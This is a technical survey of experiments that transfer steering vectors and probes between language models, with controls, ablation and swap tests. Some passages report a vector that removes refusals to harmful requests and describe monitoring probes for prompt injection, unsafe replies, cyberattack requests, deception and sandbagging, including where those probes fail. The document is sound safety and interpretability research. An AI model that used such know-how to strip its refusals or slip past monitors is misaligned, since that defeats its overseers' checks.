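Vitenko's VERS experiments have the most complete controls and the largest receiving models. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering and often interrupt themselves with "Wait" to check a step. Vitenko built a vector in Qwen3-1.7B to make the model continue without these interruptions.

Vitenko took 35 points in one reasoning text where the model was about to start such a check. At each point, the reader described earlier turned the hidden state into a written description that ended with a prediction of what would come next. He replaced that prediction with one in which the derivation simply continues. The second network turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. The average difference between the original and edited states gave the vector, called the "continue" vector here.

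He then used ridge maps to transfer it to three larger models and added it at paragraph breaks while they solved 400 maths problems. The prediction was that the models would express doubt less often and write less. Paragraphs with a marker of doubt, such as "Wait", fell by 88 to 92 percent. The table shows how much the token count fell, with negative numbers where the answers became longer.

| Vector added | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
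|---|---|---|---|
| Continue vector from the 1.7B model, mapped | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Mean difference built in the larger model | 26.7% | 25.9% | not run |
| Mean difference from the 1.7B model, mapped | 22.0% | 30.6%* | not run |
| Random vector from the 1.7B model, mapped | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5%* |

The mean difference is the average hidden state before an ordinary paragraph minus the average before a "Wait" paragraph. The starred figures come from a different set of questions, which Vitenko used to tune the steering strengths. On that set, the continue vector saved 42.4 percent in the 30B model, so the 30.6 percent below it is the weaker result.

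The random vectors are the most convincing control. They went through the same maps but made the answers longer, so neither the maps nor the disturbance from adding a vector can explain why the transferred vector made the answers shorter.

More surprisingly, the continue vector from the 1.7B model shortened answers more than a mean difference built in the larger model itself. This is probably because the continue vector is better at shortening answers, not because transfer improved it, since it also beat the mean difference in the 1.7B model, by 31 to 20 percent on a standard set of maths problems. Measuring the loss in transfer requires comparing vectors built in the same way. In the 8B model, the mapped mean difference shortened answers by 22.0 percent and the native one by 26.7 percent, so the transferred vector kept about 82 percent of the effect.

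The savings are similar at every size partly because of how Vitenko tuned the steering strength. For each model, he considered only strengths that reduced accuracy only slightly on the tuning questions, and chose the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. He used 0.75 for the 8B and 30B models and 1.5 for the 235B model. The results show that some usable strength exists at each size, but not that the vector works equally well at each. He also did not match the vectors on a measured side effect.

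Vitenko tested the reversed vector only in the 1.7B model, where it worked. Subtracting the continue vector at a strength of 0.25 raised doubt paragraphs per answer from 29 to 53, and a similar run at 0.5 gave 80. At full strength the count reached 223, but over half the answers hit the length limit.

He also tried to build a vector for doubt directly, by editing the descriptions to predict "Wait, let me double-check that." Adding it did not clearly change the number of doubt paragraphs at any strength, though it made answers 3 to 15 percent longer, which could be mistaken for success. Counting doubt paragraphs also has a weakness, because random vectors can change the count. On one set of maths problems, the effects of three random vectors on the count in the 1.7B model ranged from a 5 percent rise to a 33 percent fall, even though all three made the answers longer.

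The count also covers only English words. In one example where Vitenko banned those words, the model still checked its work, but in Chinese. The continue vector at full strength made the 1.7B model switch to Chinese in 37 percent of its answers to competition problems, so doubt may have fallen less there than the count suggests.

### Steering a model into another language

Chen and colleagues tested whether steering changes the language a model answers in, which is easy to score. For each of 20 European languages, they built a vector from parliamentary proceedings by subtracting the average hidden state on English text from the average on text in that language. They steered Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B and counted how many answers to 163 English prompts were in the intended language. Without steering, at most 1 percent were.

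Their method differs slightly from adding a vector at a chosen strength. If v is the vector, scaled to length one, they replace each hidden state h with

h + (z − v·h)v,

where z is the average of v·h over text in the target language. This sets the component along v to its usual value for that language. They measured z in the receiving model, so the direction came from the small model but the strength required text in a known language from the large one.

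| Language | Native vector in the 9B model | 2B vector in the 9B model | 9B vector in the 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 77% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% | 63% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 60% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% | 64% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 48% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 2% |

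In the 9B model, transferred vectors produced the intended language in more than half of the answers for six of the 20 languages, and in at most 4 percent for twelve. For five of those twelve, the native vector failed too. For the other seven, including Greek and Czech, the native vector worked at least some of the time, so something went wrong in the transfer. Across all 20 languages, the average success rate was 32 percent for native vectors and 22 percent for transferred ones, but almost none of the individual languages were close to these averages.

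Chen and colleagues trained their map on English-language web text, and languages that appear more often in that text transferred better. The likely reason is again that the anchor texts vary too little in the concept, so adding Greek and Czech anchor texts might fix the failures.

French shows the opposite problem, because the 9B model's native vector barely worked while the transferred one did well. Chen and colleagues capped the plotted ratio of the two at 1, which hides such cases. The 9B model's French vector produced French in 77 percent of answers after transfer to the 2B model, so it was not simply wrong. It may contain a harmful component that the map removes, or the steering strength may have been badly set. Testing each vector at several strengths would help show which.

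These results need a random-vector control less than the others do, because adding a random vector is unlikely to make a model write fluent German. A steering test is much easier to interpret when the behaviour almost never occurs by accident.

The same group had less success with vectors for following instructions about answer format. The transferred vectors never beat native ones, and small-to-large transfer was generally weak. The group suspects the map was the cause, because they built these vectors at the end of chat prompts, just after special formatting tokens that the map was not trained on. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples.

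### Removing refusals and shifting multiple-choice answers

Bello and colleagues used the same two Gemma models to test a vector for refusing harmful requests. They built it from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts, steered the larger model at a range of strengths, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each response was harmless. The native and transferred vectors reduced refusals similarly. But each rate was measured from 15 responses, so a rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, and the experiment could detect only large differences between the vectors.

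Their second test used multiple-choice questions about a model's inclinations, such as whether it agrees that secrecy helps it reach its goals. They recorded how strongly the 9B model preferred one option to the other under each vector. For most tasks, the two sets of preferences were highly correlated across questions.

The two sets of steered preferences can correlate highly even if the vectors have unrelated effects, because both sets come from the same model. They would agree perfectly if neither vector did anything. Suppose the unsteered preferences vary across questions with a standard deviation of 3, and each vector adds its own unrelated changes with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation would still be 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. The comparison should use the change from the unsteered preference, which is zero when a vector does nothing.

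Bello and colleagues added the map's offset to every transferred vector, so steering with random vectors transferred the same way would show how much of the effect came from the offset.

Bello and colleagues also describe concurrent work, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), which mostly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and found mixed or negative results with linear maps. It also trained the map on the data from which it derived the steering vectors, which can make transfer easier. If a linear map reproduces the strong model's hidden state for every labelled text, it also reproduces the average for each class. The transferred mean difference then equals the strong model's own mean difference, and the weak model's vector adds no information. Using anchor texts that are separate from the concept data avoids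 this problem.

### What a successful test leaves open

Successful steering with good controls shows that the transferred vector can cause the behaviour in the strong model. This is more than a probe can show, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose the model's preference for the true answer is 3x + y, where x and y are two coordinates of its hidden state. If x stays at zero on ordinary text, the model's usual answers depend only on y, but adding a vector along x will still steer it strongly. To find out whether the model relies on a direction, one has to remove it or swap its value between inputs.

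A steering vector can also produce the predicted behaviour by changing something that only accompanies the concept. The false answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular misconceptions, so a vector that made a model less likely to repeat common claims would make it seem more truthful. Sadeghi and Becker's prompts also told the models to take questions literally and to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain. When they dropped this instruction and slightly changed the prompt's layout, the effect of Gemma's native truthfulness vector fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The vector may have worked partly by strengthening the instruction's effect.

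Vitenko's results are a clearer sign of an additional effect. In a separate test on the 1.7B model, the continue vector and the mean difference each removed about 90 percent of doubt paragraphs, but the continue vector shortened the model's reasoning by 55 percent, compared with 27 percent for the mean difference. The continue vector must therefore change something besides how often the model expresses doubt.

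To tell a concept apart from something that accompanies it, a tester needs cases where the two predict different behaviour. For truth, these could be questions whose correct answer is also the popular one. A vector for truth should still favour that answer, while a vector against common claims should make the model less likely to give it.

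## Does the strong model itself use the transferred direction?

A direction's contribution to a model's normal behaviour depends on how strongly the output responds to a change along that direction and how much hidden states naturally differ along it when the concept changes. For small changes, the contribution is roughly the product of these two quantities. In the earlier example, where the preference for the true answer was 3x + y and x was always zero, the response to x is 3 but the natural difference is 0, so x contributes nothing.

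Steering measures only how a model responds when a direction is added to its hidden state. Murphy and Brostow transferred a set of such directions between language models. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. A rotation fitted on other words preserved 92 percent of the steering effect that an unrestricted linear map achieved. This is good evidence that models respond to matching directions, but not that their hidden states move along those directions on ordinary text.

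### Removing the direction

The simplest test of use is to delete the direction and see what the model can no longer do:

1. Scale the transferred direction to length one and call it w.
2. At the chosen layer, replace each token's hidden state h with h − (w·h)w. This sets the component along w to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure the behaviour, such as how often the model correctly labels statements as true or false.
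4. Repeat with the native direction and with random weak-model vectors sent through the same map.

If labelling gets much worse than it does with random vectors, and the model still predicts unrelated text well, the model probably relies on something along w for labelling.

Setting w·h to zero can push the state far from anything the model usually produces, for example when w·h normally lies between 38 and 42. Setting it to the average, 40, removes the differences between statements without pushing the state that far.

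The formula also uses one vector both to measure the component and to subtract it, while transfer produces a probe w and a steering vector v that can differ. A version that uses both is

h − (w·h) v / (w·v).

In the earlier example with the map diag(10, 1), the strong model's state (30, 2) scores 5 on the probe (0.1, 1). The steering vector is (10, 1) and w·v is 2, so the formula subtracts 2.5 × (10, 1) and leaves (5, −0.5). This matches the weak model, where the same removal turns (3, 2) into (0.5, −0.5), which the map sends to (5, −0.5). Using the probe for both jobs would also bring the score to zero, but it would change the state differently, leaving about (29.5, −2.95).

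A model may use a direction and still give the same answers when that direction is removed, because another direction carries the same information. Suppose a model stores truth in two coordinates, x and y, which are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and it answers "true" when x + y is positive. Removing x changes no answers, but it halves the margin behind each one, from 2 to 1. A tester should therefore record the log-odds of the answers as well as the answers themselves.

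Even the log-odds may barely change if another part of the model compensates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive but become active when researchers remove another component. Later layers may also recompute the concept from other tokens.

Removing the direction at several layers at once helps with this. Another option is to train a new native probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe detects the concept. *Amnesic Probing* removes properties this way, but the procedure needs labels and removes more unrelated information at each step. If removing a single direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

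### Swapping the component between two inputs

An interchange intervention gives the component the value it has on another input:

1. Choose a base statement, which the model will judge, and a source statement. The base could be "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and the source the same sentence with "fruit".
2. Write down how the model should answer if only the truth value changed. Here it should switch from "false" to "true".
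3. Run both statements and record the hidden states h_base and h_source at the same layer and token.
4. Replace h_base with h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w and let the remaining layers run.
5. Repeat for many pairs and count how often the model gives the predicted answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In some pairs, both statements should have the same truth value, so that the predicted answer stays the same. In others, the statements should be about different subjects. If the direction encodes the word "fruit" rather than truth, a source statement about a city will not produce the predicted change.

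*One mechanism for many mental spaces* has a useful way to put swap results on a scale. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tests whether a subspace found with one type of input also works for another, and reports

(success rate − random rate) / (ceiling rate − random rate),

where the random rate comes from matched random subspaces and the ceiling from swaps within one type. The researchers decided in advance that 0.7 or more would count as success. For a transferred direction, the native direction can provide the ceiling. If swaps succeed on 45 percent of pairs with the transferred direction, 5 percent with random ones and 65 percent with the native one, the score is 40/60, or 0.67.

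*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also measures how far the answer moves when the whole input changes and when the whole hidden state is swapped. These figures show how much of the behaviour passes through the chosen layer and token.

### How a swap can mislead

A direction can predict the concept, steer the output and pass the swap test even if the model never uses it. Suppose one part of a model has a state of two numbers, (c, d). c is 1 when the concept is true and −1 when it is false, but nothing later in the model reads c. Changing d would change the output, but d is always 0 when the model runs normally. The model computes its output in other parts of the network.

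Now swap along w = (1, 1)/√2, with (1, 0) as the source and (−1, 0) as the base. The source has a component of 1/√2 and the base has −1/√2, so the difference is √2. The new state is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Now d is 1, so the output changes as predicted, but through a route the model never used. Swapping c or d alone would not change the output, because nothing reads c and d is 0 in both states. Removal has the same weakness, since deleting the component along w turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the output.

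Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary", and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. To find a direction for this name order, they used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it produces the predicted outputs.

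They searched the MLP activations in layer 8 and the hidden state after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP, a feed-forward block, contributes little to this task. It has 3,072 activations, but a matrix compresses them to 768 numbers before they reach the rest of the model, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the rest of the model.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
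|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100 percent means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot influence the output, and swapping the entire MLP did not help at all. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect. Every part of the hidden state can affect some later computation, so for this direction they removed the part that three attention heads known to copy the correct name cannot read.

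They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect of such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

Transferred directions are usually applied to the hidden state after a layer, where Makelov and colleagues consider this problem less likely. The directions also haven't been optimised to change the strong model's output. But errors in the map can still mix an unused route into the transferred direction. In the two-number example, the native mean difference points exactly along c. If the transferred direction is (4, 1), only 14 degrees off, the same swap sets d to 0.47, almost half the effect of the fully misleading direction.

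### The dispute over "illusions"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as ordinary facts about how a network arranges its information. They also argue that the test of removing the inert part can reject a correct direction.

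Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had built. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the middle number plus the last one. The middle number is always 0, so x affects the output only through the last number. Replacing the last number's value for input 1 with its value for input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). The same swap along this remainder raises the output only to 1.8, so the test makes the real route look like an illusion.

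That result holds only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps with vectors of length one, and at that length the remainder changes the output all the way to 5, so the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same remainder apart from its length, so it passes too. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because the remainder still includes the last number, which varies with the input. The test is informative only alongside a check of how much the remainder varies on real inputs.

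Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of this small network makes the misleading direction look like the real route. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the hidden state that bypasses it.

The groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 Small gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. They note that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50 percent in preference, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so three components that each have an effect of this size could together flip the answer.

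In their own run, Wu and colleagues got about 70 percent accuracy for swaps in the hidden state and 4 percent in the MLP. Both groups therefore agree that the model stores the name order in the hidden state.

Another objection is that, for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction only has to force one particular answer.

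The exchange suggests that tests of a transferred direction should also swap in the full hidden state, use test pairs with new names and wording, and report both flipped answers and log-odds. The direction is suspect if swapping it has an effect but swapping the whole state does not. If both swaps have an effect, a larger one from the direction is not suspicious by itself, since the good direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole state.

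If labels are available, the tester can also split the transferred direction into the part along the native mean difference and the remainder, then swap each part separately. Apart from sampling noise, the native mean difference contains only what changes with the concept. If the strong model really uses the transferred direction, swapping that part alone should therefore preserve much of the effect. In the two-number example, swapping either part alone has no effect.

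### States the model never produces

No input produces the state (0, 1) in that example. Swaps often create such states, even though every value in them comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the states for a class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can give a point √2 · r from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that mean differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all produced states in language models that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

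This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. It is a problem if the altered state activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues show how adding a mean difference can do this. A state has four numbers, (p, q, r, s), and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

unit 1: 0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s − 0.5

unit 2: q − 0.5

unit 3: p + q − r − s

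The network answers "A" if the three outputs sum to more than zero. The mean difference between the A and B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
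| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering appears to work for both B states. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through unit 1, which an A state also uses. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. This difference can't be seen from the answers alone.

The activated unit can also change the network's answer in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 and a value from the context both support a third answer, C. The steered state still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it gives C, which a natural state would not. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones.

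They also reduced the problem by training alignments to keep swapped states close to natural states with the intended values. On artificial data, this cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while swap accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Alignments with smaller distances tended to work better on classes outside their training data (R² = 0.73). A smaller distance makes a swap less likely to activate a silent unit, but doesn't rule this out.

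Translated hidden states are riskier. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) notes that a state translated from another model is much further from the state it replaces than a substitute from the same model is. It is therefore safer to take both the base and the source state from the strong model and use the map only for the direction.

### Swaps between two models

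*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests whether models use the same information by swapping parts of their hidden states. The method learns one rotation for each model, so that a small block of the rotated hidden state can move from either model to the other, or between two inputs in the same model. It trains the rotations so that, after a swap, the receiving model behaves as the source value predicts. The paper reports the accuracy of the worst-performing swap direction.

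Most of the experiments used small networks that read a series of tokens and then produced the same number of tokens. About four dimensions were enough for accurate swaps between two recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token. Model stitching, which here trains a map so one model can continue from another's state, was nearly perfect with only two dimensions.

Good performance from a stitched model is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism because stitching is an easier task. It replaces the entire state, so it only needs to produce one workable state for each output, and it can use information that the source model itself ignores. Swapping states in both directions makes the task harder.

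Grant also compared a recurrent network with a transformer. Their hidden states looked fairly similar on standard correlation measures, but swaps worked poorly. Earlier work had found that the transformer recounts the tokens at every step instead of relying on a stored count. So two models can have similar hidden states but use them differently.

Grant trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model to be toxic or nontoxic. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but swaps between two nontoxic models showed no significant advantage. Grant also warns that the method is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity from the swapped block.

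The same idea could test a frozen direction. The tester would take the weak model's score for a source statement, then move the strong model's state for a second statement along the transferred steering vector until the transferred probe gives the same score. If both models use the direction in the same way, the strong model should then answer the second statement as the weak model's score predicts, even when the two models disagree about the source statement.

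### Maps that can align anything

Swap tests are part of a theory called causal abstraction. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes it as a set of definitions for when two causal models are equivalent, such as a neural network and an algorithm it might implement. If the two are equivalent, swapping a value in the network should have the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

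This test becomes meaningless if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map matches the two. The main reason is that hidden states usually retain all the information in the input. A flexible map can use that information to compute the desired answer itself and then set the hidden state to whatever makes the network output it, so passing the test doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

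They showed this by testing Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent swap accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. The 410M model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. The swap accuracy of linear maps was much closer to the model's own accuracy, though sometimes higher.

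The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful control, and so is repeating the whole procedure on a strong model with random weights. A linear map fitted only to anchor texts is much less flexible than a nonlinear map trained on the strong model's answers, so it is much less likely to fit a mechanism that the strong model doesn't use. This advantage shrinks if the tester adjusts the map to improve swap accuracy.

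### Features that keep a role and gain another

Chen and colleagues examined how individual features behave after transfer from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. They started with two entropy features, which are associated with how confident a model is in its next token. Entropy features have large vectors that lie mostly in directions with little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. Both features kept these properties in the larger model, which shows that their geometry transferred but doesn't test whether the larger model uses them to adjust its confidence.

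Chen and colleagues did test another feature's effect by removal. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and a head with nothing useful to copy often attends to the start-of-text marker. Some features switch a head off by directing its attention there. When the researchers removed one such feature's contribution to a head's input, the head attended less to the marker. After transfer, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that responded in the same way.

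However, the transferred feature also switched on attention in GPT-2 Medium, which Chen and colleagues describe as somewhat mysterious. The share of the feature in directions with little effect on token scores rose from 0.27 to 0.77, so its geometry changed considerably, though they count this property as preserved.

GPT-2 Medium has more than 200 attention heads after the layer where the feature was inserted, so finding one that responds as expected is not very surprising. Repeating the search with random transferred features would show how often this happens by chance. Checking all the heads, not just the one with the expected response, also reveals additional roles like this one.

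## Do the results hold on new prompts, tasks and settings?

A transferred direction can pass every earlier test on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Its score can also overstate how well it works even on the kind of prompt tested. This happens when the tester tries several layers, steering strengths or thresholds on the same prompts and keeps the best result, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck.

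### Keeping building, tuning and testing apart

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They built steering vectors meant to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning. They trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would mention the hint, and chose the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on the test items. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the chosen probes had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.70.

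The best of many useless probes could score close to that. With 140 test items, 70 of each kind, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. The best of 40 independent useless probes would on average score 2.2 standard errors above 0.5, or about 0.61. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, so picking the best one inflates the score by less than this, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are optimistic.

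For a truth probe, a safe split could look like this:

| Texts | What they decide |
|---|---|
| 5,000 unlabelled anchor texts | The map |
| 400 questions with true and false answers | The direction |
| 200 other questions | The layer, the correction for scatter and the steering strength |
| 100 other questions | The alarm threshold |
| 300 other questions | The reported score |
| 300 questions from a different source | The reported score after a change of data |

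The tester fixes each choice before moving to the next row, and uses the last two sets only once. Tuning on strong-model labels weakens the case for transfer, because a native probe could have learned from the same labels. Bakker and Louizos avoided such tuning by choosing the source probe that transferred best to other models for which they had labels.

Related prompts need to stay in the same data split. If "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" is used to build the direction, "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'fruit'" can't be used as a new test. The same applies to paraphrases, translations and all answers to one question. Alpman and Altun kept sycophancy prompts about the same claim together and removed near-duplicates between their prompt-injection datasets.

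Related items also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If each question has m answers whose errors correlate at ρ, the variance of an average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Sadeghi and Becker's TruthfulQA test set had about 7.2 answers per question. With ρ = 0.2, the factor would be 2.24, which would make the confidence interval 1.5 times as wide. They accounted for this by resampling each question together with all its answers.

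### The anchor texts limit where a direction works

The texts used to fit the map (the anchor texts) matter as much as those used to build the direction. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred directions between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, 110 pairs in all. They tested one direction for making models refuse requests, one for picking the correct answer from several candidates, and one for detecting sentiment. The table shows how the anchor texts changed the results. The first three columns of figures give the transferred direction's effect or accuracy gain as a share of the native direction's.

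| Anchor texts | Refusal steering | Correct answers, ARC (science exams) | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

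The native sentiment probe reached 89.5 percent. The third row is the fairest estimate for a direction that will be used on unfamiliar prompts, because the map in the second row was fitted on prompts from the task.

The format of the anchors matters too. The map fitted on general questions recovered only 16 percent of the ARC gain, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The anchors contained only questions, but the direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

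The 102 percent result has limited practical use because the added prompts were equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, and anyone who can collect those can build a native refusal direction from them. The result is still good evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways, even when they differ greatly in size. When the anchors included task prompts, a vector from a 1B Llama model had 101 percent of the native effect in a 70B Llama model.

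Armstrong and colleagues also propose a score for predicting such failures without labels from the strong model. To compute this coverage score, they apply the ridge shrinkage described earlier to a mean difference, using the variation of the anchors in the weak model, then divide the vector's new length by its original length. If ridge keeps 90 percent of the first coordinate and 20 percent of the second, the vector (3, 4) shrinks to (2.7, 0.8), so its coverage is 2.8 / 5, or 0.56. Coverage tracked how well transfer worked across more than 16,000 runs. However, a high score can't show that the strong model represents the concept the same way, because the calculation doesn't use the strong model's hidden states.

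### When the model and the data both change

A monitor for a new model will often also face new kinds of text. Bakker and Louizos tested both changes together, using probes on relative representations. The table shows their AUROCs averaged over related datasets, except for maths, where they trained on MATH (competition-style problems) and tested on GSM8K (school-level word problems). The last column is the first column minus the two separate losses.

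| Probe | Same model, same data | New model | New data | Both new | Expected if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in trivia | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.829 |
| Unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.850 | 0.779 | 0.724 | 0.717 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.705 | 0.715 |

Changing the data led to a larger loss than changing the model in all three rows. For safety and maths, the loss from changing both was roughly the sum of the two separate losses. A tester who changed only the model would see between a third and about half of the eventual loss. The maths comparison is less certain, because correctness may be harder to predict on GSM8K.

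The safety average also combines two very different scores. Probes trained on the real conversations in Toxic-chat reached 0.796 on the curated prompts of BeaverTails, but probes trained on BeaverTails reached only 0.651 on Toxic-chat. Bakker and Louizos found that Toxic-chat examples were farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails examples were from the Toxic-chat anchors, so poor coverage may again partly explain the gap.

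### Is the transfer to blame?

To find out, the tester runs a native probe through the same change, after building it from the same old data as the transferred probe. A second native probe, built from the new data, shows how well any probe of this kind can do there. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

new-data native − transferred = (new-data native − old-data native) + (old-data native − transferred).

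The first part is a weakness of the old training data, and the second is the loss from transfer.

A probe can lose much of its accuracy on a new task even without being transferred between models. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it in the same model. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging. If a probe transferred into this model had scored 0.58, it would be 0.29 below the probe trained on sandbagging, but only 0.03 of that gap would come from the transfer.

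On GSM8K, a native probe trained on MATH scored only 0.630, while Bakker and Louizos's transferred probes scored 0.705, so the transfer doesn't explain their low score. In the earlier GPT-OSS-20B test, native probes still worked well, so the transfer caused the failure.

Alpman and Altun's prompt-injection results are harder to interpret, because much of the transfer loss on new data was probably already present on the original data, hidden because both probes scored near the ceiling. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, called deepset. The native probe's score fell from 0.999 to 0.950, and the transferred logistic regression's fell from 0.990 to 0.846. On the d′ scale, the transferred probe kept only about 72 percent of the native probe's separation on the original dataset and 62 percent on deepset.

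Replacing the 600 question-answering anchor sentences with 600 from prose, code, dialogue and non-English text mostly fixed the problem. It raised the AUROC on deepset from 0.835 to 0.944, averaged over a larger set of model pairs. The mean-difference probe improved from 0.781 to only 0.887, so it was not the best probe to transfer here.

Both transferred and native probes were weak on long documents. Alpman and Altun tested probes trained on short prompts on injections hidden in documents of about 4,000 tokens. The transferred probes scored 0.72 to 0.76 and the native probe scored 0.77, while a word-count classifier trained on long documents scored 0.84. They did not establish why the probes were weak.

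*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found a much worse failure in native probes for cyberattack requests, which even a perfect transfer would preserve. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of long ones, probably because the average dilutes the signal. A 900-token request makes up only 0.1 percent of a 900,000-token prompt. Using the highest moving average instead cut the misses on long attacks to 2 percent, but raised false alarms on ordinary long prompts from 0.5 to 14 percent.

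The original probe also has to work before a transfer result can be informative. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes in 17 languages and applied each to the other 16. Four performed no better than chance even in their own language, so their low scores in the other languages were not evidence about what the languages share.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well any particular threshold works. Alpman and Altun set a threshold on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, aiming for 5 percent false alarms. On the earlier harmless prompts with alarming words, which came from a test set called XSTest, that threshold gave 31 percent false alarms for the transferred probe and nearly as many for the native one.

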